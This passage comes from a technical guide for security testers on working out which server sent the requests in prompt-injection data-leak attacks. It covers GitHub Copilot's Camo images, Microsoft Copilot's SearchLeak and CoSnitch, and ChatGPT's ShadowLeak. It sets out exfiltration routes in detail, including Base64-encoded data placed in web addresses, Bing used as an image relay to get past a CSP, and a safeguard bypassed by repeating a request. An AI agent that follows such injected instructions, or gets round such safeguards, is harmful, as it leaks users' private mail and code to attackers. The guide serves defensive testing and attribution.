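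A simpler option for a tester who controls the listener is to have it send the header `Cache-Control: no-cache`, which GitHub recommends for images that change. The header tells a cache to check with the original server before reusing a copy. The listener should send it from the first response, since a copy stored earlier without it may remain in use. GitHub also lets people delete a stored copy with a PURGE request to the Camo address, but asks them to do this sparingly because every GitHub user then has to request the image again. A new address with a new token avoids the old copy without affecting anyone else.

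A missing callback is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is safe. Camo may have used a stored copy, or Copilot may have ignored the injected instructions on that attempt. To check GitHub's fix, a tester could put one new image in a README and try to get Copilot to display a second new image. If only the README image produces a callback, Camo and the listener are working, and caching cannot explain the difference. The tester would then need to check whether Copilot's answer contained the second image. If it did not, the test doesn't show whether the chat page would have loaded it.

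The number of callbacks also doesn't reliably show how many people were affected. Ten readers may cause only one request if nine of them receive the stored copy. An answer that spells out a long file may cause hundreds of requests even if only one person reads it.

### Who read the data and who set off the requests

Copilot Chat read the private repository, using the permissions of the person who had asked the question, and turned the text into a sequence of images. Camo, GitHub's proxy, received signed image addresses and downloaded what they pointed to, as it does for a README, so it did not need access to the repository. Because every request came from Camo, an investigator might conclude that the proxy had read the private text. The investigator would still contact the right company, since GitHub was responsible for both components, but would send its engineers to look for a break-in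 at the wrong server.

A user was involved even though the requests came from a server's address. The user asked Copilot about the pull request, and the user's browser requested the images as it displayed the answer. The user did not have to click anything for the injected instructions to work, but the images would not have loaded without a browser displaying the answer.

A tester can confirm the browser's role on a version of a product that still displays images. The browser's developer tools should show a request to `camo.githubusercontent.com` shortly before each callback. The tester can then block that host in the test browser and repeat the test with new addresses. If the callbacks stop, the browser was triggering them. In an attack like ShadowLeak, where OpenAI's own servers sent the data, blocking hosts in the browser would not stop the callbacks.

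Even a confirmed Camo request does not show that Copilot was involved, because anyone who has a signed address can request it with a command-line tool and Camo will fetch the image. Testers should keep the signed addresses private and avoid opening them by hand during a test.

### What leaked and who could see it

The two versions of the attack exposed the same private text but would have left very different evidence.

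| | Link that the user clicks | Images loaded through Camo |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | User's click | Browser displaying the answer |
| Fetcher | User's browser | Camo |
| Source address | User's connection | Camo's network |
| Private text | In the address itself | One character per request |
| User's IP address | Exposed | Hidden from the attacker |

In the image version, the attacker could obtain code, passwords and unpublished vulnerability reports from any private repository the user could open. The attacker also learned roughly when the browser displayed the answer. The user's IP address and browser details went only to GitHub, so the attacker could identify the user only from the stolen text or from knowing who was likely to read the pull request. GitHub could find victims more easily, because its servers had received the browsers' requests and could have logged them.

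As with images proxied by Teams, the user's employer would have seen only ordinary traffic in a basic firewall log, in this case to a GitHub domain. The employer could not have blocked that domain without also removing outside images from ordinary pages. A company that decrypts its web traffic could look for many Camo requests in quick succession.

GitHub hid the user's IP address by proxying images, which other code-hosting products do not always do. GitLab's *Proxying assets* explains that on a GitLab server run by a customer, an outside image in a comment can load directly and reveal the reader's IP address to the server hosting the image. Administrators can prevent this by setting up a proxy, and GitLab recommends go-camo.

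## SearchLeak and CoSnitch: two different fetchers on Microsoft's servers

GitHub's proxy fetched only addresses that GitHub had signed. Bing had no such restriction in SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise that the data security company Varonis made public in June 2026. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the user's browser loaded an image from Bing, and Bing's servers then requested an address on the attacker's server. In August, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) described a flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of the assistant, in which Copilot's own browsing service contacted the attacker's server.

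Both attacks began when a user clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft page and ended with private data in the attacker's log. Looking up the source address would probably give Microsoft's name in either case. But a fix to how the browser displays answers would stop SearchLeak but not CoSnitch.

### The SearchLeak route

The link opened Copilot's search page with a prompt already in the address, and Copilot followed that prompt as if the user had typed it. The data then took this route:

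1. The browser opened the search page at `m365.cloud.microsoft`. Microsoft could log the account and the whole link. The user's employer could log the host name and, if it decrypts web traffic, the attacker's instructions.
2. Copilot searched the user's mailbox and wrote an answer containing an image. This happened inside Microsoft's cloud, where Microsoft could log it. Microsoft also lets a customer's administrators search prompts and responses.
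3. The browser requested the image from `www.bing.com`. Bing could log the user's IP address, the browser's headers and the full image address, which contained both the stolen text and the name of the attacker's server. The employer could log a connection to Bing.
4. Bing's servers requested the attacker's address. The attacker could log Bing's source address, its headers and the stolen text. The employer's network did not carry this request.

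Microsoft had two protections against images like this. One turned any HTML in an answer into plain text by wrapping it in a code block, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it loaded the image before the HTML was wrapped. A tester who looked only at the finished answer would see a harmless code block.

The other protection was the page's CSP, which blocked the attacker's server but allowed every host under `bing.com`. One of those hosts runs Search by Image, which downloads a picture to analyse it. This is an ordinary public feature, and Microsoft's *Using Bing Visual Search* says users can paste in an image's address. Because Bing needed no signature, the attacker could put an entire email title into one request, whereas CamoLeak had needed a request for every character.

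When Embrace The Red tested Microsoft's 2023 fix for Bing Chat, the new CSP also allowed images from four Bing hosts, including `www.bing.com`. This does not prove that anyone could have used Search by Image against Bing Chat.

Many servers will fetch an address that a stranger supplies. *Server Side Browsers* (2022) describes an attempt to get websites to request a page on the researchers' server. About 6% of the domains did so, and 16% of those used a real browser with JavaScript enabled. The experiment did not measure how common this is among hosts on CSP allowlists, but it suggests that anyone reviewing an allowlist should check each host for features that fetch addresses.

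An allowlist can also fail without a relay. In ForcedLeak, the researchers owned an allowed domain, so a browser displaying the image would have contacted them directly and exposed the user's IP address. In SearchLeak, only Bing received the user's IP address.

### The CoSnitch route

The CoSnitch link also contained a prompt, along with an undocumented setting that made Copilot run it as soon as the page loaded. Varonis learned about the setting from Copilot, by repeatedly asking why a link could not start a prompt automatically. The attack then worked as follows:

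1. The browser opened the link at `copilot.microsoft.com`, where the user was already signed in. Microsoft and the employer could log the same things as in the first hop of SearchLeak.
2. Copilot read data from accounts the user had connected to it, such as Gmail or Google Drive. Microsoft could log this, and Google could log that Copilot had used its authorised access.
3. Copilot encoded the data, added it to an address and passed the address to its browsing service. Only Microsoft could log this step.
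4. The browsing service requested the address from the attacker's server. Microsoft could log the outgoing request, and the attacker could log its source address, headers and data. The employer could log nothing.

The browser had no role after the first hop. Copilot displayed no image, so the CSP did not apply. Varonis reports that the prompt ran to completion even if the user closed the tab immediately.

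In an earlier attack on Copilot Personal, described in Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), the leak also continued after the user closed the tab. The attacker's server replied to each request with a further instruction, and Copilot followed it by sending another request with more data. The server's replies must therefore have reached the assistant, which would not happen if Bing had only downloaded a picture for analysis.

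### What Microsoft publishes about its fetchers

If a registry lookup returns Microsoft's name, the request could still have come from many senders, including ChatGPT and Microsoft's cloud customers. Microsoft documents more specific checks for its search crawler, Bingbot. Bing (2012) recommends a two-way DNS check like Google's, and genuine host names end in `search.msn.com`. Microsoft also publishes Bingbot's IP addresses as a JSON file and offers a web tool, Verify Bingbot, according to Search Engine Land's *Microsoft list of Bingbot IP addresses released*. Wright points out in a guide to verifying the crawler that these methods can disagree about the same address. Bing warned in 2012 that its addresses can change at any time, so a tester should save the result of each check on the day of the test.

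Search by Image may identify itself as Bing's crawler. While investigating a different flaw in Bing's image processing, the security company XBOW got Bing to request an image from a server that XBOW controlled. The request came from Bing's infrastructure with a user agent containing `bingbot/2.0`, which independently supports Varonis's account of the last hop in SearchLeak. A SearchLeak callback could therefore look like a routine crawler visit, and a tester who filters out crawler traffic would discard it.

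XBOW also found that the behaviour depended on the Bing backend that handled the image, so other requests might look different. A tester can get a current example by manually submitting an image with a new token to Bing and recording the callback. If a suspicious request has the same headers and comes from the same network, Bing's image fetcher becomes a much more likely sender.

An address outside Bingbot's published range could still belong to Bing. Cloudflare's *Bing's Site Scan blocked by a managed rule* explains that Site Scan, a Bing tool that checks websites for search problems, uses other addresses and fails the Verify Bingbot test. Microsoft has a separate fetcher for page snapshots, which identifies itself as `MicrosoftPreview/2.0`, according to Cloudflare's *Microsoft Preview*.

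*Microsoft Copilot*, a reference page on AI search, reports that as of 29 August 2026 it could find no Microsoft documentation of a user agent or IP range for Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant. Some bot directories list Copilot user agents, but the page could not trace any of them to Microsoft. It says that Copilot's search answers rely on pages collected by Bingbot, but that does not establish which user agent the browsing service sends when it opens a page during a conversation.

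Microsoft's documentation for the Microsoft 365 versions describes a different step, in which Copilot turns a prompt into a short search query and sends it to Bing without user or company identifiers. Administrators can find these queries in Microsoft's audit log. The SearchLeak image request probably would not appear among them, because it came from the browser. The documentation gives no user agent or source address for page fetches.

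The two services may also share infrastructure. Microsoft says that Copilot Studio, its product for building custom agents, reaches the web through Bing's APIs, even when the agent's builder has specified particular web addresses. If Copilot Personal works similarly, a CoSnitch callback could also come from a Bing IP address. A match with Bingbot's range would then make it likely that Bing was involved, but it wouldn't show whether the browser or the assistant had triggered the request.

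### A real Bingbot visit with another cause

Even a verified Bingbot request close to the time of a test may be unrelated to the assistant. In *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT's agent to open a new URL on his website. Just over a minute after the agent's request, a second one arrived with Bingbot's user agent, and Microsoft's tool confirmed that the IP address was Bingbot's. When he repeated the test with other new URLs, he got visits from the Russian search engine Yandex and again from Bingbot.

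Willison published his conclusion that ChatGPT was leaking the addresses. Traffic to his site passes through Cloudflare, and a reader then asked whether he had turned on its Crawler Hints feature, which tells search engines when a site's content changes. He had, and it explained the extra visits.

A SearchLeak test on the same website could have produced a similar pair of requests, one from Bing's image fetcher and one from its crawler, Bingbot. Testers should turn off such features on the listener, then open a new address there without using the assistant. If Bingbot still requests that address, its visits are not evidence of a leak.

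### Tests that separate the two routes

Browser activity is better evidence than the source address, because the browser takes part in one route as far as Bing but only in the first hop of the other. The table lists the results to expect in an authorised test of an assistant with similar flaws. Microsoft has fixed both original flaws.

| Check | Browser and Bing, as in SearchLeak | Browsing service, as in CoSnitch |
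|---|---|---|
| Owner of the source address | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft |
| User agent | `bingbot/2.0` in XBOW's test | Not documented |
| Browser's network record | Request to Bing containing the token | No request containing the token in an image address |
| Bing blocked in the test browser | No callback | Callback still arrives |
| Tab closed before the answer appears | No callback expected | Callback still arrives, according to Varonis |
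| Random word on the page the listener returns | Copilot does not receive it | Copilot may repeat it |

The browser's network record is the most direct check. The tester has to start recording before opening the link, because the image request may be sent within seconds, and should keep the record if the page reloads. Searching the record for the token works better than searching for the listener's full address, since browsers often encode punctuation when one address contains another. A request to Bing shortly before the callback, with the same token and private phrase, connects the browser to that callback. The link may contain the token too if the tester put it in the prompt, so the tester should check the destination of each matching request.

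Closing the tab gives clear evidence only if the timing is right. The SearchLeak route needs the browser only until it sends the image request to Bing. After that, Bing has the address and can produce a callback even if the tab is closed. The tester should therefore close the tab after Copilot has accepted the prompt but before any of the answer appears, and check the network record to confirm that no request went to Bing. The conversation must not be open in another tab or on a phone, because that copy could load the image.

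A callback that arrives after the tab has closed is stronger evidence than a missing one. Some assistants stop working when the browser disconnects, so a missing callback could mean that the service cancelled the task before opening the page. The model may also behave differently between attempts. Several runs with the tab open and several with it closed, each with a new token, would show whether closing it makes a consistent difference.

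Varonis does not report a closed-tab test for SearchLeak, so the expected result in the table is based on its description of the route. For CoSnitch, Varonis states the result but does not publish the times when the tab closed and the request arrived.

### How much the published logs prove

Varonis printed one example request for each attack. The second is shortened here:

```
SearchLeak   GET /Your_Security_Code_847291/img.png
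CoSnitch     GET /exfil/SGV5LCBNeSBwYXNzd29yZCBp... HTTP/1.1
```

The CoSnitch example also has a Host header, which names the server that received the request. The long string is Base64, a common way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols that anyone can decode. The full string decodes to a short email containing a password.

These lines show how private data fits into a URL. They contain no source address, user agent or time, so either line could have come from Bing, from Copilot's browsing service or from a person using a command-line tool. Varonis may well have had these details, because the host name in its CoSnitch example belongs to Pipedream, a service that normally records a request's headers as well as its path. Publishing the details would have let other testers compare them with their own callbacks.

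Readers therefore depend on Varonis's description of both routes. Its description of SearchLeak is well supported, because the CSP explains why the attack needed Bing, and XBOW separately observed Bing fetching an image from an outside server. For CoSnitch, the evidence that a server made the request is the closed-tab result and the similar behaviour in Reprompt, both reported by Varonis.

Microsoft's advisories do not name the fetchers. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the notice for SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), describes a command injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot and does not mention Bing or the CSP. The notice for CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), published the day Varonis released its report on the flaw, names the product as Copilot Web and credits a Varonis researcher and two other people. Microsoft rates both flaws critical, with CVSS scores of 6.5 for SearchLeak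 and 8.8 for CoSnitch. The higher score covers possible changes to data and disruption of the service as well as disclosure, so it does not help identify which server sent the request.

### Whether the CoSnitch request looks like any other

Varonis says the CoSnitch request is indistinguishable at the network level from Copilot's other page fetches. This is plausible for the source address and headers, because the attack used the same feature that opens a page when a user asks for a summary. But Varonis does not publish an ordinary request for comparison. A tester could generate one by asking Copilot to summarise a harmless page on the listener, then compare it with the attack request. A match would make the attack harder to spot, but it would also help the tester attribute the request to the browsing service.

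The statement is too broad if it includes the address. Microsoft's systems build the request, so Microsoft can read the path before encryption. A long Base64 string going to an unfamiliar host just after Copilot reads a user's mailbox is unusual enough to check. Base64 may get past a filter that searches for the word "password", unless the filter decodes it first.

Reprompt is evidence that Copilot could detect some of these leaks. When Varonis asked it to fetch an address containing a secret phrase, a safeguard removed the phrase from the first request. Varonis then had Copilot perform the action twice, and the second request went out with the phrase intact because the safeguard did not apply to later requests.

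Varonis also says that Copilot's activity looks normal to security tools. The employer's tools would record even less, because the request to the attacker never crosses the employer's network. SearchLeak leaves more evidence for the employer to find. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* passes on advice to watch for unusual requests to Bing's image endpoints. A company that decrypts web traffic could look for Bing image requests that came from a Copilot page and contain another server's address.

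### Fixes for SearchLeak

The first place to fix SearchLeak is the display of answers. Varonis recommends sanitizing the output as the browser displays it, so that unfinished answers get the same treatment as finished ones. This would stop the image request before the CSP check.

Varonis also recommends checking allowlists for domains that fetch URLs supplied by users. Microsoft could replace the entry for all of `bing.com` with only the hosts or paths that Copilot needs for its own pictures. A CSP can restrict requests by host or path, but it ignores the path after a redirect, so a path restriction might not be enough for a host that both serves pictures and redirects visitors.

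The endpoint itself is harder to close because, as XBOW notes, reverse image search is meant to fetch submitted images. Bing could still refuse requests that shouldn't start a search. When a Copilot page loads an image from Bing, a current browser sends `Sec-Fetch-Dest: image` and `Sec-Fetch-Site: cross-site`, while a search from Bing's own page would normally send different values. Rejecting the first combination would keep the feature available but make it much less useful as a relay for images on other websites.

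Microsoft says it has fully mitigated SearchLeak and customers don't need to do anything, but it doesn't say which of these parts it changed. If a retest produces no callback, the tester still can't tell which part changed, because fixing any one of them would break the route. A tester can check the page's current CSP in the browser's developer tools to see whether it still allows all of Bing. If it does, another image that escapes the display filter could reach the same relay, unless Bing has changed the endpoint.

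### Fixes for CoSnitch

None of those changes would affect CoSnitch, where the browsing service has to refuse the address. Anthropic limits Claude's fetches to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. The same rule would help here if Copilot applied it to the complete address, because the attacker's prompt contained only the beginning of the address and Copilot added the private data afterwards. Checking only the host name would let the request through.

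Copilot handled text from the link as though the user had typed it, so a rule that allows addresses supplied by the user would also allow the attacker's server. Microsoft could require a keypress before running any prompt that arrives in a link, and could ask for confirmation before opening an outside address once Copilot has read a connected account. After Reprompt, Varonis advised keeping safeguards in force for repeated actions and follow-up requests, which would close the gap that let the second request through.

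Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025. Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026 but did not ship the CoSnitch patches until 18 August 2026, which suggests that the Reprompt patch did not cover every way of misusing the browsing service. Microsoft has not said whether the August patches restrict the browsing service or only stop links from running prompts. If they only stop links from running prompts, a prompt injection that reaches Copilot through a web page or an email could still try to send data out through the browsing service.

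## ShadowLeak: requests sent by OpenAI's own browsing service

CoSnitch resembled ShadowLeak, an earlier attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that Radware published in September 2025. ShadowLeak copied data out of a user's mailbox after the attacker sent a single email. In both cases, the AI company's own servers contacted the attacker. Copilot's page fetcher has no known user agent or address list, while OpenAI publishes both for several of its services.

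### From the email to the request

Deep Research spends between five and 30 minutes reading websites and files on a topic and then writes a report. Users can also connect it to accounts such as Gmail and GitHub. Radware demonstrated the attack with Gmail:

1. The attacker sent the user an email that looked like routine office business. It contained a prompt injection, which an attacker could hide with tiny or white text.
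2. The user asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about a new employee.
3. The agent read the mailbox, including the attacker's email and a genuine one that gave the employee's name and home address.
4. The agent encoded those details in Base64, added them to a web address on the attacker's server and passed the result to its browsing tool.
5. OpenAI's servers requested the web address, and the attacker's server received the details.

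ChatGPT did not ask for confirmation and displayed nothing unusual. Radware calls the attack "zero-click" because the user never had to open the email or follow a link. In the company's demonstration, the attack began only after the user asked a question, although Radware (2025) says in its press release that no prompts were needed. The callback could have come at any point in a run of up to half an hour, so a tester should keep the listener running until Deep Research delivers its report.

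### Success rates and log evidence

Radware's first attempts failed because the agent refused, or searched the web for the suspicious address instead of opening it, so the listener would have received nothing. A later version sometimes made the agent request the right address, but without the employee's details. A token with an empty value can therefore come from an assistant that followed only part of an injection, as well as from a scanner.

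Radware's technical write-up reports that the final version of the email worked every time in repeated tests. In a separate advisory, Radware reports a success rate of about half for a simple instruction with a plain web address. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints part of an email that Radware also published and gives a success rate of 50%. Radware used several variants of the email, so the figures may describe different versions. Neither company states how many times it ran the test.

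If an attack worked half the time, a tester who tried it once would have an even chance of seeing no callback and recording a pass. Four independent attempts would reduce the chance of seeing no callback to one in 16, or about 6%.

Radware's text gives no log line, source address or user agent for the requests. When the researchers asked the agent what tools it had, it described one called `browser.open()`, which makes web requests directly. A model can describe its own tools wrongly, but requests began to arrive when the researchers told the agent to use this one. ChatGPT also displayed no image that the user's browser could have loaded. The requests therefore probably came from a server at OpenAI, although a published source address would have let other people check.

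Because of the encoding, a tester who searched the log for the original text would find nothing. For example, if the mailbox contained the made-up phrase `heron-4471`, it would arrive as `aGVyb24tNDQ3MQ==`.

### The fix and what came after it

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service like HackerOne, and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware published the flaw on 18 September.

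OpenAI already had the `url_safe` check for images at that time, but Radware saw no comparable limit on the addresses that the browsing tool could open. A tester who tried only images could have concluded that ChatGPT blocked all requests to unfamiliar servers, when the block applied to images but not to the browsing tool.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes the rule that OpenAI then introduced, which let ChatGPT open a web address only exactly as received, with nothing added. Radware reported a bypass on 26 September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025.

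By March 2026, OpenAI had extended Safe Url, its check for addresses that are not already public, to searches and page visits in Deep Research. Testers now have to record whether anyone approved a request after a Safe Url warning, because a callback that follows an approval is not a silent leak.

### What the employer could not see

The user's device sent nothing to the attacker's server, so the attacker did not learn the user's IP address or browser details. The employer also had no outgoing request to record or block. Radware notes that even a strict list of permitted websites would not have helped, since such a list applies only to traffic on the employer's network.

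The attacker's email contains the name of the attacker's server and stays in the mailbox unless someone deletes it. An administrator who learns that name can search every mailbox for it. Google could log that ChatGPT had read the user's mail, but the user had asked it to, so that entry alone wouldn't indicate an attack. Only OpenAI could log the outgoing request together with the account behind it.

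OpenAI also had to fix the flaw, because it ran both the agent and the browsing tool. An employer's main option was to stop staff from connecting mailboxes to an agent that could also open web pages. Radware suggests removing hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, but considers this less effective than continuously checking whether the agent's actions match what the user asked for.

### Whether ShadowLeak was the first

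In its advisory, Radware describes ShadowLeak as the first zero-click prompt injection in ChatGPT that leaks data from the service's own side. In its press release, Radware makes the broader claim that ShadowLeak is the "first purely server-side sensitive data leak", without mentioning a particular product.

The broad version of the claim is doubtful, because the ChatGPT-User log line that Embrace The Red published suggests that an OpenAI server had sent chat data to an outside listener two years earlier. The log line doesn't show whether the user had to click anything, so it doesn't disprove the narrow version. Radware doesn't describe any search for earlier cases.

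The advisory also compares ShadowLeak with EchoLeak, but wrongly places EchoLeak's leaking image in the ChatGPT client. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Radware's distinction between the two still holds, because EchoLeak depended on an image loading in the user's browser and ShadowLeak did not.

### Narrowing down a request from OpenAI

A registry lookup for an OpenAI request is likely to return Microsoft's name, so OpenAI's documentation is more useful. It lists four user agents for web requests, each with its own file of IP addresses. OpenAI also publishes a file for ChatGPT's connections to outside services and another for Codex cloud, the hosted version of its coding agent.

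| Sender | Reason for the request | Name in the user agent | Address file |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | A user asked ChatGPT or a custom GPT something | `ChatGPT-User/1.0` | `chatgpt-user.json` |
| OAI-SearchBot | Crawling for ChatGPT's search features | `OAI-SearchBot/1.4` | `searchbot.json` |
| GPTBot | Crawling for material that may train models | `GPTBot/1.4` | `gptbot.json` |
| OAI-AdsBot | Someone submitted the page as a ChatGPT ad | `OAI-AdsBot/1.0` | `adsbot.json` |
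| ChatGPT connectors | Plugins, connectors, GPT Actions and shopping | Not listed | `chatgpt-connectors.json` |
| Codex cloud | Connections to services such as GitHub | Not listed | `chatgpt-agents.json` |

Requests from an attack like ShadowLeak should carry the name ChatGPT-User, because a user's question started the agent. OpenAI's description covers "certain user actions" but does not mention Deep Research, so the tester should confirm this by asking Deep Research to open a harmless page on the listener. The question should include the page's full address, since OpenAI's checks may stop the agent from opening a new address it found elsewhere.

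The other three names suggest different explanations. GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot crawl automatically, so a request from either may mean that the planted address has appeared on a public page. If the address also contains the mailbox phrase, the data had probably leaked before the crawler arrived. OAI-AdsBot visits only pages that someone has submitted as an advertisement, and no one should ever submit a test address as one.

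If the log shows a request for `robots.txt` shortly before the callback, the callback is more likely to have come from a crawler. Websites use this file to tell crawlers what they may visit. OpenAI documents special user agents that OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot use when they fetch it. OpenAI also says the file's rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a user has asked for the page.

In ShadowLeak, the Gmail connector read the mail and the browsing tool contacted the attacker. A callback from the connector addresses would instead suggest that someone had set up the listener as a plugin or GPT Action.

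OpenAI's example user agent for OAI-SearchBot begins with the full Chrome 131 user agent for a Mac and gives the crawler's name only at the end, so a log viewer that cuts off long lines may show what looks like a person's browser. Version numbers also change, so a search of the log should use the crawler's name without the number. An earlier copy of OpenAI's page gave version 1.3 for both OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot and had no address file for OAI-AdsBot.

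### Matching an address to a range

The user agent is only text, so the next step is to compare the source address with the published ranges. For example, in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *[bug] unpublished IP addresses*, a customer, msandersfresha (2026), complained about seven addresses that had connected to their chat app, including 172.170.1.82. Another customer had seen the range 172.170.1.80/28 in use with the user agent `openai-mcp/1.0.0`. MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect assistants to outside tools.

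An IPv4 address has 32 bits, written as four numbers of eight bits each. The `/28` means that the first 28 bits are the same for every address in the range. The other four can vary, which gives 2⁴ = 16 addresses. Here are the start of the range, the customer's address and a third address for comparison, with a bar after the 28th bit:

```
172.170.1.80   10101100.10101010.00000001.0101|0000
172.170.1.82   10101100.10101010.00000001.0101|0010
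172.170.1.96   10101100.10101010.00000001.0110|0000
```

The first two lines agree up to the bar, so 172.170.1.82 is in the range. The third line differs in the 27th and 28th bits, so its address is outside the range.

The same check works in ordinary numbers. The first three numbers account for 24 bits and have to match exactly. The last number then falls into a block of 16. Dividing 82 by 16 gives 5 with a remainder of 2, and 5 × 16 = 80, so the block starts at 80 and ends at 95. Since 82 lies between them, the address matches. Python's standard library gives the same answer:

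```
from ipaddress import ip_address, ip_network
ip_address("172.170.1.82") in ip_network("172.170.1.80/28")   # True
```

Calculating whether OpenAI's file covers a range is more reliable than searching the file for the range's text. The second customer had reported 51.59.24.64/27, which covers 32 addresses, from 51.59.24.64 to 51.59.24.95. The file listed the same addresses as two ranges, 51.59.24.64/28 and 51.59.24.80/28, so a text search for the `/27` would have found nothing.

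The tester should check the address against all six files and record every match. Wright's *Verify ClaudeBot IP Addresses* reports that OpenAI's crawler files partially overlap, so a match in one does not rule out another service. If several files match, the tester has to use the user agent and the timing to identify the service.

### Why the file must be saved on the day

When the first customer complained, the latest connector file was dated 24 June 2026 and did not contain 172.170.1.82. OpenAI replaced it on 8 July with a version that covered all the addresses in the thread. A log entry from 172.170.1.82 would therefore have matched the July file but not the June one.

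Both results are correct for the file used, so the report of a test should include a copy of the file and its `creationTime`, which records when OpenAI made that version. If an address does not match, checking a later file can also help, because OpenAI may have started using the address before publishing it. A match in a later file is weaker evidence than one from the day of the test, because OpenAI rents capacity from cloud companies and a rented address may have had a different user a few weeks earlier.

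Downloading the file in advance also avoids access errors later. In another forum thread, *Cannot access chatgpt-user.json*, a user got an error opening the file, though it worked for the person who replied.

Someone replying on OpenAI's behalf in the thread about unpublished addresses called the address ranges "best effort" and strongly recommended mutual TLS instead, in which ChatGPT proves its identity with a certificate when it connects. OpenAI documents this for plugins, so it would not help identify an ordinary page fetch. Willison found that ChatGPT's browser-operating agent also signs its requests, but a tester can't assume that other OpenAI fetchers do.

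### What a match leaves open

OpenAI's IP ranges identify its network, not a user or workspace, so the source address would not distinguish even two employees of the same company.

A match also doesn't show that the injection worked. Anyone with a ChatGPT account who sees the planted address could ask ChatGPT to open it, and OpenAI's servers would then send a genuine ChatGPT-User request. The mailbox phrase guards against this, because an outsider would not know it. If each test mailbox has its own token and phrase, a callback that combines the token from one with the phrase from another means that the test setup is faulty or an agent has read both mailboxes.

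### How Anthropic and Google identify similar requests

Anthropic and Google also have separate user agents for fetches made at a user's request, but their address lists divide the traffic differently.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| User agent | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Several, including Google-Agent |
| Address list | Its own file | One file shared with two crawlers | Three files for user-triggered requests |
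| `robots.txt` | May not apply | Obeyed | Generally ignored |

Anthropic names three bots. ClaudeBot collects training material, Claude-SearchBot improves search results, and Claude-User opens pages in response to questions. A source address on Anthropic's list indicates that the request came from Anthropic, but all three bots share the list, so only the user agent can show which bot sent it. A separate page documents the browsers Anthropic hosts for Claude, which use the name Claude-Agent.

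When Wright examined the list in August 2026, it contained 23 ranges covering 1,091 addresses. Wright placed 18 of the ranges in Google's cloud and three in Microsoft's, judging by the address blocks rather than a registry lookup. None were IPv6, the newer and longer address format, so a genuine Claude request over IPv6 could not have matched the list. A tester can avoid this ambiguous result by giving the listener only an IPv4 address.

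Cloudflare's *Claude-User* lists two versions of the name that differ only in whether the contact address has capital letters. A search that ignores case will find both.

Google's category is broader. It includes any fetch that a user requests, even one by a customer's website on Google's cloud, so a match in its general files doesn't establish that an AI product was involved. AI agents that run on Google's infrastructure use the name Google-Agent. PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity* reports that their addresses appear only in `user-triggered-agents.json`, not in the two older files. Gemini Notebook, which fetches pages that users add as sources, now identifies itself as Google-GeminiNotebook. Google supported its old name, Google-NotebookLM, until August 2026, so log filters written before then may miss its requests.

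Differences in how the fetchers treat `robots.txt` can distort a test. Many people set up a listener with a `robots.txt` that disallows all crawlers, to keep the log clean. Claude-User should not request the planted page from such a listener, but ChatGPT-User and Google's fetchers still might. A tester comparing the three products could then credit Claude with resisting the injection when Claude-User was only following `robots.txt`.

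### The same name from a developer's computer

Requests with the Claude-User user agent do not always come from Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually runs on a developer's own computer and reads web pages with a tool called WebFetch. According to Anthropic, WebFetch sends a user agent that begins with Claude-User.

In *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, McCanna recorded Claude Code fetching a page with a request that went directly from the local machine to the website, with Claude-User in its user agent. The website therefore received the developer's IP address, and the request did not pass through Anthropic's servers.

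| | Claude app | Claude Code's WebFetch |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | Anthropic's network | The machine running Claude Code |
| User agent | Begins with `Mozilla/5.0`, contains `Claude-User/1.0` | Begins with `Claude-User` |
| `Accept` header | Not documented | Prefers Markdown to HTML |
| Employer's firewall | Cannot see or block the request | Can do both if the machine uses its network |
| Internal websites | Out of reach | Within reach if the machine can open them |

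The user agent for the Claude app comes from a request recorded in *Claude API* (Willison, 2025). Claude Code's user agent may differ further. Docs.rs, which hosts documentation for Rust software, has the code of a third-party port that adds `claude-code` and a version number after the name. According to a comment in the code, this lets website owners recognise requests from the local tool. Since Anthropic did not publish that code, a tester should compare it with a real request from the version under test.

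A Claude Code request won't match Anthropic's list, so a tester may dismiss it as coming from an impostor. An impostor could send identical headers from a home connection, so the tester should compare the source address with the test computer's public address. If Claude Code runs as an automated job on a build server, the request would come from that server's network instead.

A tester can check this more directly with a second listener on a private network. Anthropic's servers cannot reach a private address such as 192.168.1.100, but McCanna points out that a local WebFetch can. If the tester asks Claude to open a page at that address and the listener receives a request, the request came from inside the network.

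A missing callback has other possible causes. Claude Code sessions in a terminal now start in a mode where a classifier reviews each fetch and can block it, usually without asking the user. WebSearch, a separate tool, runs on Anthropic's servers and returns titles and addresses without opening the pages, so it should not contact the listener. Claude Code may use a command-line program such as `curl` instead of WebFetch. That request would come from the same computer but normally carry the program's own user agent, so a tester who searched the log only for Claude-User would miss it.

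## Link previews fetched by Slack, Telegram and other chat platforms

Claude Code can contact the listener from a developer's own computer. It may also cause a callback without contacting the listener itself, by posting a link in a chat channel. Many chat apps fetch posted links to build previews, which developers call unfurling.

The sender's device can request the page and attach the preview to the message, or the recipient's device can request the page when the recipient opens the message. A server belonging to the chat platform can also request the page for both of them, in which case the listener does not record either user's IP address.

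### How Popa tested 16 messengers

*You've Been Previewed* (Popa, 2021), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, compared link previews in 16 messaging apps. Popa ran the main experiments in November and December 2020. His test page, on a university web server, contained Open Graph tags, which are hidden labels that specify the title, description and picture an app should show.

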